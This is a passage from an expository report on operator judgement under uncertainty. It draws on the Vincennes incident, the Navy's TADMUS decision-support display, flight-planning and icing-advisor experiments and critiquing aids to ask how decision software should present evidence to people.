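Story generation worked well in one encounter that the same research group reconstructed. In 1988 an Aegis cruiser was escorting an unarmed flagship through the Persian Gulf when two Iranian F-4 fighters took off and began circling, coming closer each time. One of them locked its fire-control radar on to one of the ships, which would have justified shooting it down. The American commander tried to imagine a pilot who meant to attack, but he could not explain why such a pilot would fly in plain view and keep his radar on even while heading away, especially since the Iranians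 had trouble maintaining their radars and used them sparingly. Harassment explained all of this behavior, so the commander held fire. But he set a minimum range and told his crew to watch for a sudden turn away, which a pilot makes after releasing a missile. The fighters eventually left.

### How a wrong assessment survives

The same process that lets operators recognize a situation quickly can also keep them from noticing that they have misjudged it. An operator who has the wrong type of situation in mind watches the wrong cues and pursues the wrong goal. That may be why the air-threat officer aboard the Vincennes never looked at the altitude on his own console.

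Expectations should also be what rescues the operator, because a surprise is a sign that the assessment may be wrong. However, a single surprise is usually easy to explain away. Suppose the paramedic is 90% sure of a panic attack, which is odds of 9 to 1 against a heart attack. Suppose also that sweating, nausea and jaw ache are each twice as common in heart attacks as in panic attacks. Any one of these signs would only lower the odds to 4.5 to 1, or 82%. It is then still reasonable to think that the room is hot, that the patient ate something bad, or that she has been clenching her teeth. But if the signs are independent, all three together give

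9 × ½ × ½ × ½ ≈ 1.1

or odds of about 1.1 to 1, which is close to a coin toss. A paramedic who explains away each sign and goes back to being 90% sure before noticing the next will never get there. Each explanation is plausible, but the paramedic has failed to keep a running total. Real symptoms tend to occur together, so the true drop would be smaller, but the mistake would be the same.

A fixation error is a failure to revise an assessment as the situation changes. Véronique De Keyser and David Woods, who named it, described three forms in 1990 among people who run hazardous systems. Some operators stick to one explanation whatever happens. Others consider many explanations but never the right one, and still others remain convinced that nothing is wrong.

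Jenny Rudolph studied the problem in anaesthesia trainees treating a simulated patient whose breathing tube was blocked. Some fixed on a plausible but wrong diagnosis. Others, also unsuccessfully, went through one diagnosis after another without testing any of them properly, which Rudolph called diagnostic vagabonding. The more successful trainees acted on a diagnosis, then dropped it when the treatment failed. Rudolph, Morrison and Carroll later built a mathematical model of this process and concluded in 2009 that some confirmation bias is useful, because people have to hold on to an idea long enough to test it. An advisor that keeps proposing alternatives might stop an operator from fixating on one assessment but lead them to switch between assessments without testing any properly.

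In *Training Metacognitive Skills for Situation Assessment*, Freeman and Cohen object that recognition alone does not explain how experts change their minds. After interviewing 33 Army officers, they proposed that experts apply a quick test to their first assessment and stop to examine it only if there is time before they must commit, an error would have serious consequences, and there is a specific reason for doubt. Freeman and Cohen wanted to train officers in this skill.

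The third question seems to be the weak point. Operators can only doubt an assessment if they notice something odd, and their expectations make them less likely to notice. An advisor that compares the raw data with what the operator expects could give them a reason to doubt, but it has to do so early because it can't give them more time.

### What happened when researchers controlled the evidence

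Accident reports and interviews cannot show whether people weigh evidence fairly, because nobody controls what evidence those people receive. *Expert decision-making in evolving situations* (Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner, 1989) reports an experiment with Army intelligence analysts that did control it. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes the design in detail. Working in pairs, the analysts judged which of three routes an enemy would most likely take and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then received three batches of 15 reports. In each batch, three reports supported one of the two most likely routes, three supported the other, and nine were neutral.

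The analysts tended to become more confident whichever route they had chosen, although the new evidence was balanced and gave them little reason to. Afterwards they rated how strongly each of the 45 reports supported or contradicted their choice, on a scale from −2 to +2. They usually recognised contrary reports as contrary but gave them less weight than supporting ones. They often rated contrary reports as neutral and sometimes took them for enemy deception.

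Enemies do deceive, so discounting a report is not always a mistake. But an analyst who suspects deception should be just as suspicious of reports that support the favoured route, since an enemy could have planted those too. A more serious problem is that the analysts rated the reports after making their final judgement, so they may have given contrary reports low ratings to justify a conclusion they had already reached.

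Cheikes and colleagues partly addressed this in an experiment with 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. They read 60 pieces of evidence about the 1989 explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa, whose cause nobody has conclusively established. The first 30 pieces favoured two of three possible causes and contained nothing against any of the three. The other 30 included contrary evidence, mostly against those two. Half of the participants rated each piece as they read it, and the other half rated all the pieces at the end.

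Participants again gave more weight to evidence that confirmed what they currently believed, but their beliefs did not affect whether they saw a piece of evidence as confirming or contrary. The sample was small, and participants were not under time pressure, since they had up to two hours to work through documents sent by email. Still, both experiments suggest that people can recognise contrary evidence yet give it too little weight. An advisor would therefore have to explain how strongly the evidence counts, because pointing it out again would not help much.

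### Why the latest evidence sometimes wins

In several experiments, the latest evidence influenced people's judgments most, which would not happen if people always protected their first belief. In *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues set out to test a theory by Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn that predicts this effect. According to the theory, people adjust their belief after each new piece of information, and contrary information reduces a strong belief more than a weak one.

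A simplified version shows how this works. Let S be the strength of a belief, from 0 to 1, and e the strength of a new piece of evidence, also from 0 to 1. The belief then changes as follows:

- after confirming evidence, S becomes S + e(1 − S)
- after contrary evidence, S becomes S − eS

Someone starts with a belief of 0.5 and receives one confirming and one contrary piece of evidence, each with a strength of 0.5. If the confirming piece comes first, the belief rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375. If the contrary piece comes first, it falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. The order alone determines which side of 0.5 the person ends up on, whereas under Bayes' rule it would make no difference.

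Adelman and Bresnick (1995), in *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence*, tested Patriot air-defence officers in simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas. Under certain conditions, the officers made different identifications and engagement decisions when they received the same information in a different order. According to Adelman, in *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, officers keep their first impression if they can explain away the latest information. Otherwise, the latest information influences them most. Adelman reports that experienced officers reinterpreted the same information in this way both alone and in two-person teams.

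Other studies have found similar effects. Perrin and colleagues reported in 2001 that naval officers in a simulation gave the most weight to the latest evidence. *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment* (1996) describes an experiment in which family physicians read about a patient with a history of lung cancer, a brief neurological disturbance and a normal brain scan. The physicians considered a transient ischaemic attack, a temporary loss of blood flow to part of the brain, less likely when the cancer history came at the end of the case than at the beginning. Both more and less experienced physicians showed this effect.

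Adelman's explanation can reconcile these results with those of Tolcott and colleagues. The intelligence analysts could dismiss contrary reports as possible enemy deception, but a patient's history of lung cancer is harder to dismiss. On this view, people hold on to a belief as long as they can explain away the evidence against it, and once they can't, they may change their minds too abruptly.

Confirmation bias could explain why Captain Rogers of the Vincennes believed the report that the aircraft was descending, but so could a tendency to give the latest report the most weight, since it reached him just before he decided to fire. In that case, a last-minute report that the aircraft was climbing might have had just as much influence. Similarly, an advisor that raises a mistaken objection at the last moment could overturn a correct assessment, because the operator has no time to find an explanation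 for the objection.

### When intuition deserves trust

Psychologists have drawn opposite lessons from findings like these. Bias researchers, following Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, think intuitive judgement is prone to predictable errors that formal procedures can correct. Naturalistic researchers, who study experienced people at work, reply that most bias experiments leave out what makes experts good, and that those procedures can do harm.

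Some good evidence supports the naturalistic view. Klein cites an experiment by Driskell, Salas and Hall in which experienced Navy officers learned to scan all the relevant information systematically and review it before deciding. They performed worse than officers who looked only at what they needed, in any order. Cheikes and colleagues, who did find confirmation bias, concede that earlier experiments typically used fewer than ten pieces of evidence, and that looking for confirmation is sometimes the only way to discover that a vague hypothesis is wrong.

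Naturalistic researchers' other arguments are weaker. Klein reports that experienced people in a range of occupations made between 50% and 95% of their decisions by recognition, but a common method is not necessarily accurate. Naturalistic researchers also reviewed about 450 decisions by firefighters, airline pilots and intensive-care nurses. The decision makers admitted to 25 errors, and the researchers attributed 21 of them to inexperience rather than faulty reasoning. However, this count leaves out any wrong assessments that the decision makers never discovered.

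Kahneman and Klein tried to settle the dispute in a joint 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree*. They agreed that intuition deserves trust when two conditions are both met: the environment contains reliable cues to what will happen, and the person has had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues. They also agreed that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is right, because a coherent story feels convincing even when it rests on little evidence. They had originally disagreed partly because they studied different people. Klein had studied firefighters and nurses, who can learn from results, while bias researchers had often studied people making forecasts in fields where outcomes are hard to predict at all.

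Chess players meet both conditions, and fireground commanders largely do. Naval officers probably do not when recognising an attack. American crews could learn a good deal about harmless behaviour from the aircraft they routinely challenged in the Gulf, but almost nothing about how a real attack looks, which they must have learned mainly from exercises and briefings. Paramedics see many patients with chest pain or rapid breathing but often hand them over before anyone has established the diagnosis. A paramedic who never hears that a patient's "panic attack" was a heart attack will be no better at recognising the next one.

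The same operator can therefore have trustworthy intuitions about one kind of situation and poor ones about another. An advisor should intervene less where operators have had good feedback, and should not use an operator's own confidence to decide when to intervene.

### Which observation would break the assessment

In the recognition model, every working assessment comes with expectations that can turn out to be wrong. An advisor could therefore name an observation that would count against the current assessment. This would be more useful than general advice to keep an open mind, which gives the operator nothing to check. The commander who faced the F-4s chose such an observation himself when he told his crew to watch for a sudden turn away. Rogers also reacted to a failed expectation when he held fire because the ship had detected no radar emissions.

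An advisor needs to know which expectation is active and which observation would break it. In the three cases discussed so far, it might work from something like this:

| Working assessment | What the operator expects | What should prompt a challenge |
|---|---|---|
| The patient is having a panic attack | Her symptoms ease as she breathes slowly | Sweating and jaw ache persist, or the ECG shows signs of a heart attack |
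| An F-14 is attacking the ship | It descends and uses its radar | It climbs steadily and sends only a civil code |
| Two F-4s are harassing the ship | They keep circling in plain view and then leave | One turns away suddenly, or they cross the minimum range |

An observation is most useful when it would be unlikely if the assessment were right and likely if a specific alternative were true. The airliner's steady climb met this test better than its radio silence did, but it was not conclusive. An advisor should therefore describe the climb as a reason to doubt the assessment, not as proof that the aircraft is harmless.

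The advisor can sometimes infer what the operator expects from the operator's earlier actions. Aboard the Vincennes, the crew had labelled the track "F-14". A paramedic might select "panic attack" on a tablet or answer a one-word question. To avoid the drift towards the user's view that Everett and colleagues found, the software should assess the raw data before it receives any sign of what the operator expects, and only then compare its assessment with the operator's.

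The advisor should also keep a running list of signs that conflict with the operator's assessment, since people tend to lose track of them. By the time the patient mentions her jaw, the paramedic may already have explained away the sweating and nausea, so the screen should show all three signs together.

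## What did the US Navy's decision support system of the 1990s achieve?

In the 1990s the US Navy built an experimental display that listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of an aircraft. In a simulator, experienced officers who had the display picked out the important aircraft sooner and defended their ship in time more often. One purpose of the display was to help officers give up a wrong assessment, but the researchers never measured whether it did.

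The display came out of Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a research programme that Congress funded after the Vincennes shot down Flight 655. One branch of the programme trained crews, and the other built a decision support system for the two leaders of the air-defence team, the commanding officer and the tactical action officer.

### What went wrong with the old displays

Researchers first studied how crews failed with their existing equipment. Hutchins and Kowalski (1993), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, describe pilot sessions in which ten teams defended a simulated Aegis cruiser in the Persian Gulf. Observers noted nearly 150 errors. The most common, with 33 cases, was losing track of the overall situation. In another 21 cases, the team did not act on something a member had said. During one scenario, crew members repeatedly gave a neutral aircraft's track number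 when they meant a hostile aircraft. This confusion makes it slightly more plausible that a track number misled Captain Rogers.

The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous. Friendly countries had reasons to change sides, and friendly, neutral and hostile air forces flew the same types of aircraft. Each scenario ended with the suspicious aircraft flying away, as happens in many real encounters. This left no correct answer for scoring a team's judgement of the pilot's intent, so the researchers scored how the team made its decisions.

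Teams rarely tried to find out what a pilot intended. In one scenario, the captain could have turned the ship to see whether the approaching aircraft turned to follow it. Hutchins and Kowalski considered the aircraft's response critical evidence, but only one team tried the maneuver.

For the main baseline experiment, Hutchins and colleagues recruited six pairs of officers, each with a commanding officer and a tactical action officer. Each pair worked through four scenarios of about 25 minutes, with 11 to 14 aircraft or ships that needed attention and many more in the background. An error counted as tactically significant if it could cost lives or cause serious political embarrassment. The officers averaged 14 such errors, apparently per team in each scenario, with a range of 9 to 22. They took only about half of the actions that their rules of engagement required.

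Most of the errors were omissions, such as failing to warn an aircraft or to prepare a defence once the aircraft was close enough to fire. The researchers recorded only two wrongful engagements, which they counted as errors because the officers had skipped required steps; the aircraft were not necessarily harmless. The officers' typical failure was therefore more like the one aboard the Stark, whose captain did not defend his ship, than the one aboard the Vincennes.

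*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) lists the mental slips behind these errors. Officers confused track 7003 with track 7033, remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, or blamed one aircraft for what another had done. Some kept their first threat assessment to the end of the scenario regardless of new information. Others judged an aircraft by old intelligence or by what a similar aircraft had done earlier. Morrison and colleagues call this last habit confirmation bias, but keeping the first assessment is closer to what the term usually means.

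It is unclear how many of the errors were due to bias. Hutchins and colleagues traced them mainly to limits of attention and memory, and did not count bias separately. However, a 1993 study by Barnett, Perrin and Walrath found confirmation bias and other biases in naval personnel performing their normal air-defence duties, according to *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison.

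The baseline experiment also left out one way a wrong assessment can spread. Hutchins and Kowalski filled the four supporting positions with trained role-players because some support teams in the pilot sessions had been much better than others. This made the results easier to compare, but it also meant the officers were unlikely to hear a confident, mistaken report like the one that reached Rogers.

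### What the new display showed

The old equipment showed an aircraft's altitude as a number. To notice a descent, an officer had to remember that track 7022 had been at 14,000 feet a minute earlier and subtract the current 10,000, while also checking three or four other aircraft. The designers wanted to replace this arithmetic with pictures.

The designers also wanted to leave the decision to the officers. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison distinguish command displays, which tell the user what to do, from status displays, which explain the situation. Their system used mostly status displays. Hutchins and Kowalski had planned to hide harmless background traffic, but the later design did not filter the data because officers who tried early versions wanted to see the raw data before deciding to fire.

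| Module | What it showed | Error it was meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Track summary | Current readings with clear labels, and the system's own verdict of threat or non-threat | Misreading or overlooking a figure |
| Track profile | The aircraft's past and present altitude plotted against its distance, with the reach of its weapons and the ship's | Forgetting what the aircraft had been doing |
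| Response manager | The earliest and latest useful moment for each required action, and which actions the crew had taken | Failing to warn or defend in time |
| Priority list and alerts | The most urgent tracks in order, with the latest alert for each | Fixating on one aircraft and missing another |
| Comparison to norms | Coloured squares showing which readings were typical of a threat | Matching the aircraft to the wrong type |
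| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against an assessment, missing data, and the assumptions it required | Holding on to a first assessment despite contrary evidence |

Hutchins and colleagues say the Vincennes crew missed the aircraft's climb because they had no altitude history, which the track profile would have supplied. The profile might also have helped if the cause was instead the reused track number, because the plot would have shown track 4474 far from the ship.

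The part of the system called "basis for assessment" came closest to challenging an officer's expectations. Its designers drew on Pennington and Hastie's finding that jurors turn evidence into stories. For each possible conclusion, the software was designed to account for all the data and list the assumptions needed to explain any item that did not fit. For example, an officer who considered an aircraft a threat might have to assume that it was carrying a weapon. The officer could then send a friendly aircraft to look.

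For Flight 655, the entry under "threat" might have looked something like this:

| Heading | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence for | Took off from an airfield with F-14s, is flying towards the ship, does not answer warnings |
| Evidence against | Has climbed since take-off, sends a civil code, gives off no radar signals typical of a fighter |
| Missing | Any visual identification |
| Assumptions | It carries a weapon that can hit a ship, and it will attack even though it is climbing |

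The list of assumptions is probably the most useful part. It would have addressed the problem of officers explaining away contrary signs one at a time. An officer can dismiss the climb, for example, by supposing that the pilot will dive later. The display would keep that supposition visible next to the others, so the officer could see how much the assessment took for granted.

Some evidence supported showing what information is missing. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison cite a 1988 study by Tolcott and Marvin in which Army intelligence analysts showed less confirmation bias when a display made clear how uncertain the enemy's positions were.

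However, the module could consider only a fixed set of conclusions, and the designers assumed that each piece of data pointed to exactly one of them. The software would have had to count radio silence as evidence of either an airliner or an attacker, even though both were about equally likely to produce it. A list of reasons for "threat" and "non-threat" also could not have suggested that the military code came from a different aircraft, so the officers would have needed to think of that themselves.

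### Eight teams with and without the display

Morrison and colleagues tested the system with eight teams of experienced officers. Each team completed two scenarios with its usual displays and two with the new system added, and the researchers varied the order. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions in which many aircraft, some of them hard to interpret, appeared within a short time.

At set moments in the scenario, the researchers asked each team which tracks mattered most and compared the answters with those of five independent experts. Teams with the new display named more of the critical tracks early and midway through the scenario. Late in the scenario, the teams showed no real difference, perhaps because the critical tracks had become obvious. Recognizing critical tracks earlier gives a crew more time to check an aircraft's identity.

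Teams also took timely defensive action against imminent threats more often with the new display. But the display did not change how many warnings they issued or how many aircraft they illuminated with fire-control radar, which a pilot may take as preparation for an attack.

The researchers had predicted that teams with a better picture of the situation would take such provocative steps later. When they found no difference, several naval experts argued that warnings were a poor measure, because a well-informed commander might rightly decide against one. That objection is reasonable, but it makes the measure nearly useless, since officers might have issued more warnings because they were following their rules more closely, or fewer because they understood the situation better.

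Crews using the display also exchanged less sensor data and asked fewer questions about altitude, speed, electronic signals and identity. The display did not reduce questions about where a track was on the map, which is unsurprising because the tested version was not connected to the map.

When officers had the display, crews asked about ambiguous orders, such as those with an incorrect track number, slightly more often, though the difference was not statistically significant. Morrison and colleagues noticed that officers with the display tended to refer to tracks more precisely, and think this encouraged the crew to ask when an order was vague. If the effect is real, the display might have led someone aboard the Vincennes to ask Rogers which aircraft he meant by 4474.

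The officers spent about the same share of their conversation on intentions and future actions with the display as without it, so they did not use the time they saved to discuss what an aircraft was likely to do.

These results come from a small experiment. The drop in sensor reports only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the test appears to have used 16 paired comparisons from eight teams, presumably counting each team twice. That would overstate how certain the result is, since two results from the same team tend to be alike. The developers also evaluated their own system, although they used outside experts to decide which tracks were critical.

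### Did it help officers change their minds?

The experiment could not show whether the display reduced confirmation bias. To test that, researchers would have to give officers a misleading first impression, introduce contrary evidence later, and record who changed their assessment and when. They would also need a version with a correct first impression, to see whether the display made officers abandon correct assessments too. Morrison and colleagues instead measured which tracks officers considered important and what they did about them. An officer could correctly name an airliner as the most important track while still believing it was a fighter.

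They also lacked the resources to test each module separately, so it is impossible to tell whether the altitude plot, the reminders or the list of contrary evidence made the difference. The only clue is how the officers used the display. Observers checked once a minute and found them attending to it 66% of the time. They mostly used the upper half, which contained the track summary, the track profile and the response manager. The basis for assessment module was in the lower half.

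The officers rated the usefulness of the system as a whole at 5.97 out of 7. They thought the basis for assessment module helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time to read it, and they rated it highly for avoiding attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft. But they generally found modules made up mostly of text harder to use, so this module, which challenged an assessment most directly, was also among the least suited to an officer in a hurry.

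These ratings are the evaluation's only evidence about the effect of basis for assessment, and they show that officers expected it to prevent mistakes, but not whether it did. Morrison and colleagues also credit the system with making commanders more confident, which is an improvement only if the commanders also judged aircraft more accurately. If they did not, the system amplified their assessments, and the experiment could not have detected this because it had no correct answers to compare their judgments with.

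The designers dropped one module, comparison to norms. Officers did not like it much or use it as intended, but they did find one use for it, according to Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison. Moving the cursor over a square brought up the underlying data, such as the type of radar an aircraft was using and the missile that usually went with it. This saved the officers from asking a colleague. They apparently found the data more useful than the software's assessment of how well the data fitted a threat.

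### Later versions and the fleet

The next version, DSS-2, added its own map and replaced the priority list with a row of buttons that were reordered as priorities changed. An arrow beside each track's readings showed whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, much as Admiral Crowe had suggested after the shootdown.

The decision support system was not easy to use. In *A Benchmark Usability Study of the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Decision Support System*, Schmorrow (1998) gave participants simple tasks, such as finding a track or working out whether it was close enough to fire. The system missed his targets that participants complete 90% of the tasks and find it at least "somewhat easy" to use. It met his target for satisfaction, and all the participants believed it would be a significant step forward. Favourable ratings evidently did not mean that people could work the display,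 which is a reason for caution about the ratings in the earlier evaluation.

Schmorrow had participants rate six parts of the display but not the basis for assessment module, so his study adds no evidence on whether the module worked. The module may have played no role in his tasks, or the designers may have removed it by then.

The developers also looked for better ways to learn how officers used the display. In *Tactical Decision Making Environments*, Morrison, Marshall and colleagues tried recording eye movements, which can show whether an officer looked at contrary evidence but not whether the officer gave it any weight.

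The programme's last experiment combined the display with training, including training in critical thinking. In June 1999, when four teams had taken part, *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, described a plan to compare eight six-person teams that had both the display and the training with eight that had neither. If the first group did better, the comparison alone would not show whether the display or the training was responsible. Five more teams had used the display without the training in 1998, but mainly to help the researchers refine their procedure.

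Johnston and colleagues also used the display to review scenarios after they ended. In the Gulf, a suspicious aircraft often came within firing range while still in its own country's airspace, but the rules required the crew to verify that it had left that airspace before warning it. Inexperienced officers often handled this badly. With the display, an instructor could replay the scenario, pause it at that moment and discuss what to do next time.

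The Navy planned a formal test aboard a ship in 1999, but it is unclear whether the display ever became standard equipment. Some of the work continued in other forms. Budget cuts and more time overseas were pushing the Navy to train crews aboard ship, so McCarthy, Johnston and Paris used the programme's findings to develop a self-paced trainer. In *Air Threat Assessment*, Liebhaber and Feher later studied how Navy officers judge air threats and wrote guidelines for displaying those judgements.

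Other kinds of decision aids did reach the fleet. *Aegis Anti-Air Warfare Tactical Decision Aids* (Sylvester, Konstanzer and colleagues, 2001) describes software from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory that grew out of work on radar and how the atmosphere affects it. Such an aid may be easier to adopt because it makes predictions about physics, which a crew can test against what the radar detects. A crew can seldom find out what the pilot of an aircraft that flew away had intended. But physics would also have been relevant aboard the Vincennes, since unusual weather probably helped the false military code reach the ship.

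### Could the display speed up a wrong assessment?

The designers reasoned that a display should make the relevant features of a situation easier to recognise, because experts decide by recognising familiar situations. Such a display works well when the officer has forgotten or overlooked a fact, such as the airliner's climb.

A clearer display helps less when the data are ambiguous, because it may only help officers see what they expect more quickly. Morrison and colleagues wanted the track profile to remind officers of flight paths that would explain what an aircraft had done, but an officer expecting an attack might think of attack paths first. The profile also showed how far the aircraft's weapons could reach under worst-case assumptions. This is useful for a fighter, but if the crew has mistaken an airliner for one, the display would make the supposed danger more vivid.

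The response manager may carry a greater risk. It reminded officers which actions to take against the type of target they thought they faced. If they had the type right, the reminders prevented dangerous omissions. But if the crew had mistaken an airliner for an F-14, the reminders could have led them from warning it to preparing to fire without anyone rechecking what it was. The reminders could also have helped the crew catch the mistake, because the rules required steps that might expose it, such as radio warnings. The evaluation does not show which effect is stronger, because it counted timely defence as a success but did not test how often the officers would have fired on a harmless aircraft.

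After trying the system, officers asked to be able to override its threat assessments and priorities. Morrison and colleagues thought this was because officers reach an intermediate conclusion, such as how urgent a track is, and then interpret further data in light of it. Officers need an override when the software is wrong. But if the software then arranged its evidence and reminders around the officer's assessment, the display would appear to confirm what the officer had just entered. To avoid this, the system's original assessment and its reasons would have to stay visible after an override.

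Basis for assessment was supposed to guard against such errors, but the design gave officers little reason to consult it. The track summary, near the top of the screen, showed whether the system had classified a track as a threat. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison expected officers to turn to basis for assessment if they questioned the priority the system had given a track. Officers who agreed with a mistaken assessment would not question the priority, so those who most needed the contrary evidence would not read it. They would have been more likely to see it in the part of the display they were already using. For example, the response manager could have shown "climbing, civil code" beside a prompt to prepare to fire on Flight 655.

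## Should a machine recommend, critique or only lay out the evidence?

The answer depends mostly on how often the machine is wrong and how long the operator has. A correct recommendation saves time and improves decisions, but a wrong one can leave the operator worse off than no advice at all. Critiquing aids, which respond only after the operator has taken a step or given an answer, have the best record of correcting errors without adding many, though that record comes largely from one laboratory task with clear rules. Displays that only lay out the evidence seem to disturb the operator's own standards least but take longest to use. Most of the experiments behind these conclusions gave people plenty of time. The main exception was a simulator study in which pilots flew as ice built up on the aircraft.

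### How an early recommendation changed pilots' search

When a storm blocks the planned route, an airline crew has to find another one in flight. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) describes an experiment in which 30 airline pilots did this task, each with one of three computer aids. All three aids showed current and forecast weather on a map and calculated fuel and arrival time for any route. Ten pilots had to sketch each new route themselves, point by point. Another ten could also set limits, such as no turbulence, and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. For the last ten, the computer displayed a proposed route as soon as the case began.

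One of the four cases was designed so that the computer would propose a risky route. Thunderstorms were scattered between Cheyenne and San Antonio, some too tall for the aircraft to fly over. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain, so it proposed an eastern route between two severe storms that could easily have merged. A western route was safer. One of the ten pilots who could only sketch routes chose the eastern route, as did three of the ten who could ask the computer for a route and four of the ten who saw its proposal at the start.

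In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues write that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The counts were four pilots and one, in groups of ten, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten.

Nine of the ten pilots who saw the computer's poor proposal at the start worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of the sketching pilots and three of those who could ask for a route. But several of those who saw the proposal first rejected the western route only because moderate turbulence was forecast for its last third. They then took the computer's proposal without considering what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route. These pilots had searched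 for alternatives, as people often advise, but they judged the alternative more strictly than the proposal.

An easier case shows why sketching might help. To get round a storm, the sketching pilots had to choose each leg of the route themselves, and for one leg they had to zoom in on a point where the shortest path passed close to the forecast storm. Several then wondered aloud whether the storm might move, and six of the ten chose a route that stayed farther from it. Of the 20 pilots with a route finder, 18 took the computer's route, mostly after viewing it on a map of the whole country. Both routes were acceptable in this case. Layton and colleagues had predicted in general terms that proposals would make pilots think less about uncertainty, but they had not expected it to happen here.

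Sketching also led to errors that the computer would have prevented. In another case, four of the ten sketching pilots flew south around a storm and into headwinds, using about 3% more fuel and taking eight minutes longer, while 19 of the other 20 pilots went north. Three of the sketching pilots had never looked at the winds. On the way to San Antonio, one sketching pilot went around the entire storm system and used 24% more fuel than the western route required. The sketching pilot who chose the dangerous eastern route picked it one leg at a time and never compared it with a western one.

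Layton and colleagues suggested that the computer could show the best route on each side of a storm, or warn the pilot when a route passed too close to a developing problem. The first would work somewhat like an evidence display and the second somewhat like a critique, but the researchers tested neither.

### Wrong advice in an icing cockpit

Ice on an aircraft can change how it flies with little warning. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) surveyed regional airline pilots, and 93% of the 386 who replied said they detect ice mainly by looking for it. But pilots can't always see the tail, and a pilot who does not expect ice has no reason to look. An advisor that detects ice from the way the aircraft responds could correct a pilot's mistaken expectation that there is none.

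Sarter and Schroeder tested two versions of such an advisor in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*. Nine pilots had a status display that showed where the ice was, nine had a command display that showed them what to do, and nine had neither. Each flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tail and four without ice. The location matters because a pilot lowers the nose to recover from a wing stall but raises it to recover from a tail stall.

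The advisor was right 70% of the time. Bragg and colleagues, whose project included this experiment, report that pilots stalled in 30% of cases without an advisor, 18% with accurate advice and 89% with inaccurate advice. They do not say which display these figures refer to. If the rates held for every approach, an advisor that was right 70% of the time would have produced stalls in about 39% of them, which is worse than no advisor. To break even, it would have to be right with probability p, where

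18p + 89(1 − p) = 30

which gives p ≈ 0.83. The true break-even point could be higher, because pilots who find an advisor more reliable may check it less, so that each of its errors does more harm.

The status and command displays both helped when they were accurate and did harm when they were not. Wrong commands did more harm than wrong status information, and unfamiliar icing conditions made wrong advice more harmful. A pilot who reads that there is ice on the tail still has to choose a response, and may notice at that point that the aircraft is not behaving as it should, whereas a command removes that step. Strictly, the status display went beyond laying out evidence, because it gave a conclusion about the ice and left only the response to the pilot.

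Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable to commands unless the advisor is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues make an exception for emergencies such as a stall, when a pilot must act at once and a command may be worth the risk. That exception is hard to apply, because a pilot too rushed to interpret a status display is also too rushed to catch a wrong command. It makes sense only if the advisor is accurate enough in that kind of emergency, which a designer would have to establish beforehand.

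A later experiment limited the damage by showing pilots how confident the advisor was in its own advice. In *Supporting trust calibration* (2006), McGuirl and Sarter had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 simulated approaches with an icing advisor. Half knew only its overall reliability. The other half also saw a continually updated measure of its confidence, and they stalled significantly less often. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. This is one of the few experiments to measure whether operators changed their response while a dangerous situation was developing. Pilots could use the confidence measure without having to read an argument, but such a measure helps only if the advisor's confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong.

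### How a critiquing aid works

A recommending aid needs only a description of the problem, whereas a critiquing aid also needs the operator's answer or the steps taken so far. According to *Critiquing systems for decision support* (Irandoust, 2006), a survey for Canada's defence research agency, critiquing software must also contain some model of how an expert would perform the task and of the errors people make, along with a way to detect and report those errors.

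Some critiquing aids solve the problem themselves and then compare their answer with the user's. ATTENDING, an early aid for anaesthetists, broke the doctor's plan into goals and subgoals and checked each against its own solution. When a problem has several good answers, such an aid may criticise a sound plan merely because the plan differs from the aid's own solution.

Other aids check the operator's work against rules without proposing an answer. JANUS, an aid for kitchen designers, looked for bad arrangements of appliances and cupboards but could not design a kitchen itself. Such an aid can be useful with very few rules. A related system, HYDRA, had only 24, and Irandoust cites a study in which it helped both amateurs and professionals. But these aids cannot detect an error that no rule covers, so an operator should not assume the work is correct because the aid flags nothing.

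A rule of this kind could have exposed the false military code aboard the Vincennes by comparing positions, without the software needing to know what the aircraft was. An aid that compared answers would have had to identify the aircraft from the radar data and then flag the label "F-14" as wrong, which is harder but would have covered more kinds of mistake.

Designers also have to decide when the software should offer its critique. If it waits for the operator to ask, the critique may come too late. Irandoust describes a study in which designers consulted a critiquing aid only after they had built so much on a poor choice that it was hard to repair. An unrequested critique may come at a bad moment and break the operator's concentration. Fischer and colleagues, who built several of these systems, recommend interrupting when a choice looks poor and later choices are likely to depend on it.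 Under that rule, a critiquing aid aboard the Vincennes would have interrupted when the crew entered the label "F-14".

Critiquing software faces a difficulty in emergencies that it does not face in kitchen design. Barry Silverman, who wrote much of the early theory of critiquing, pointed out that work in a cockpit or control room is continuous. Nobody announces when one problem ends and the next begins, so the software must infer which problem an action belongs to. If it infers the wrong one, it may criticise a sensible action.

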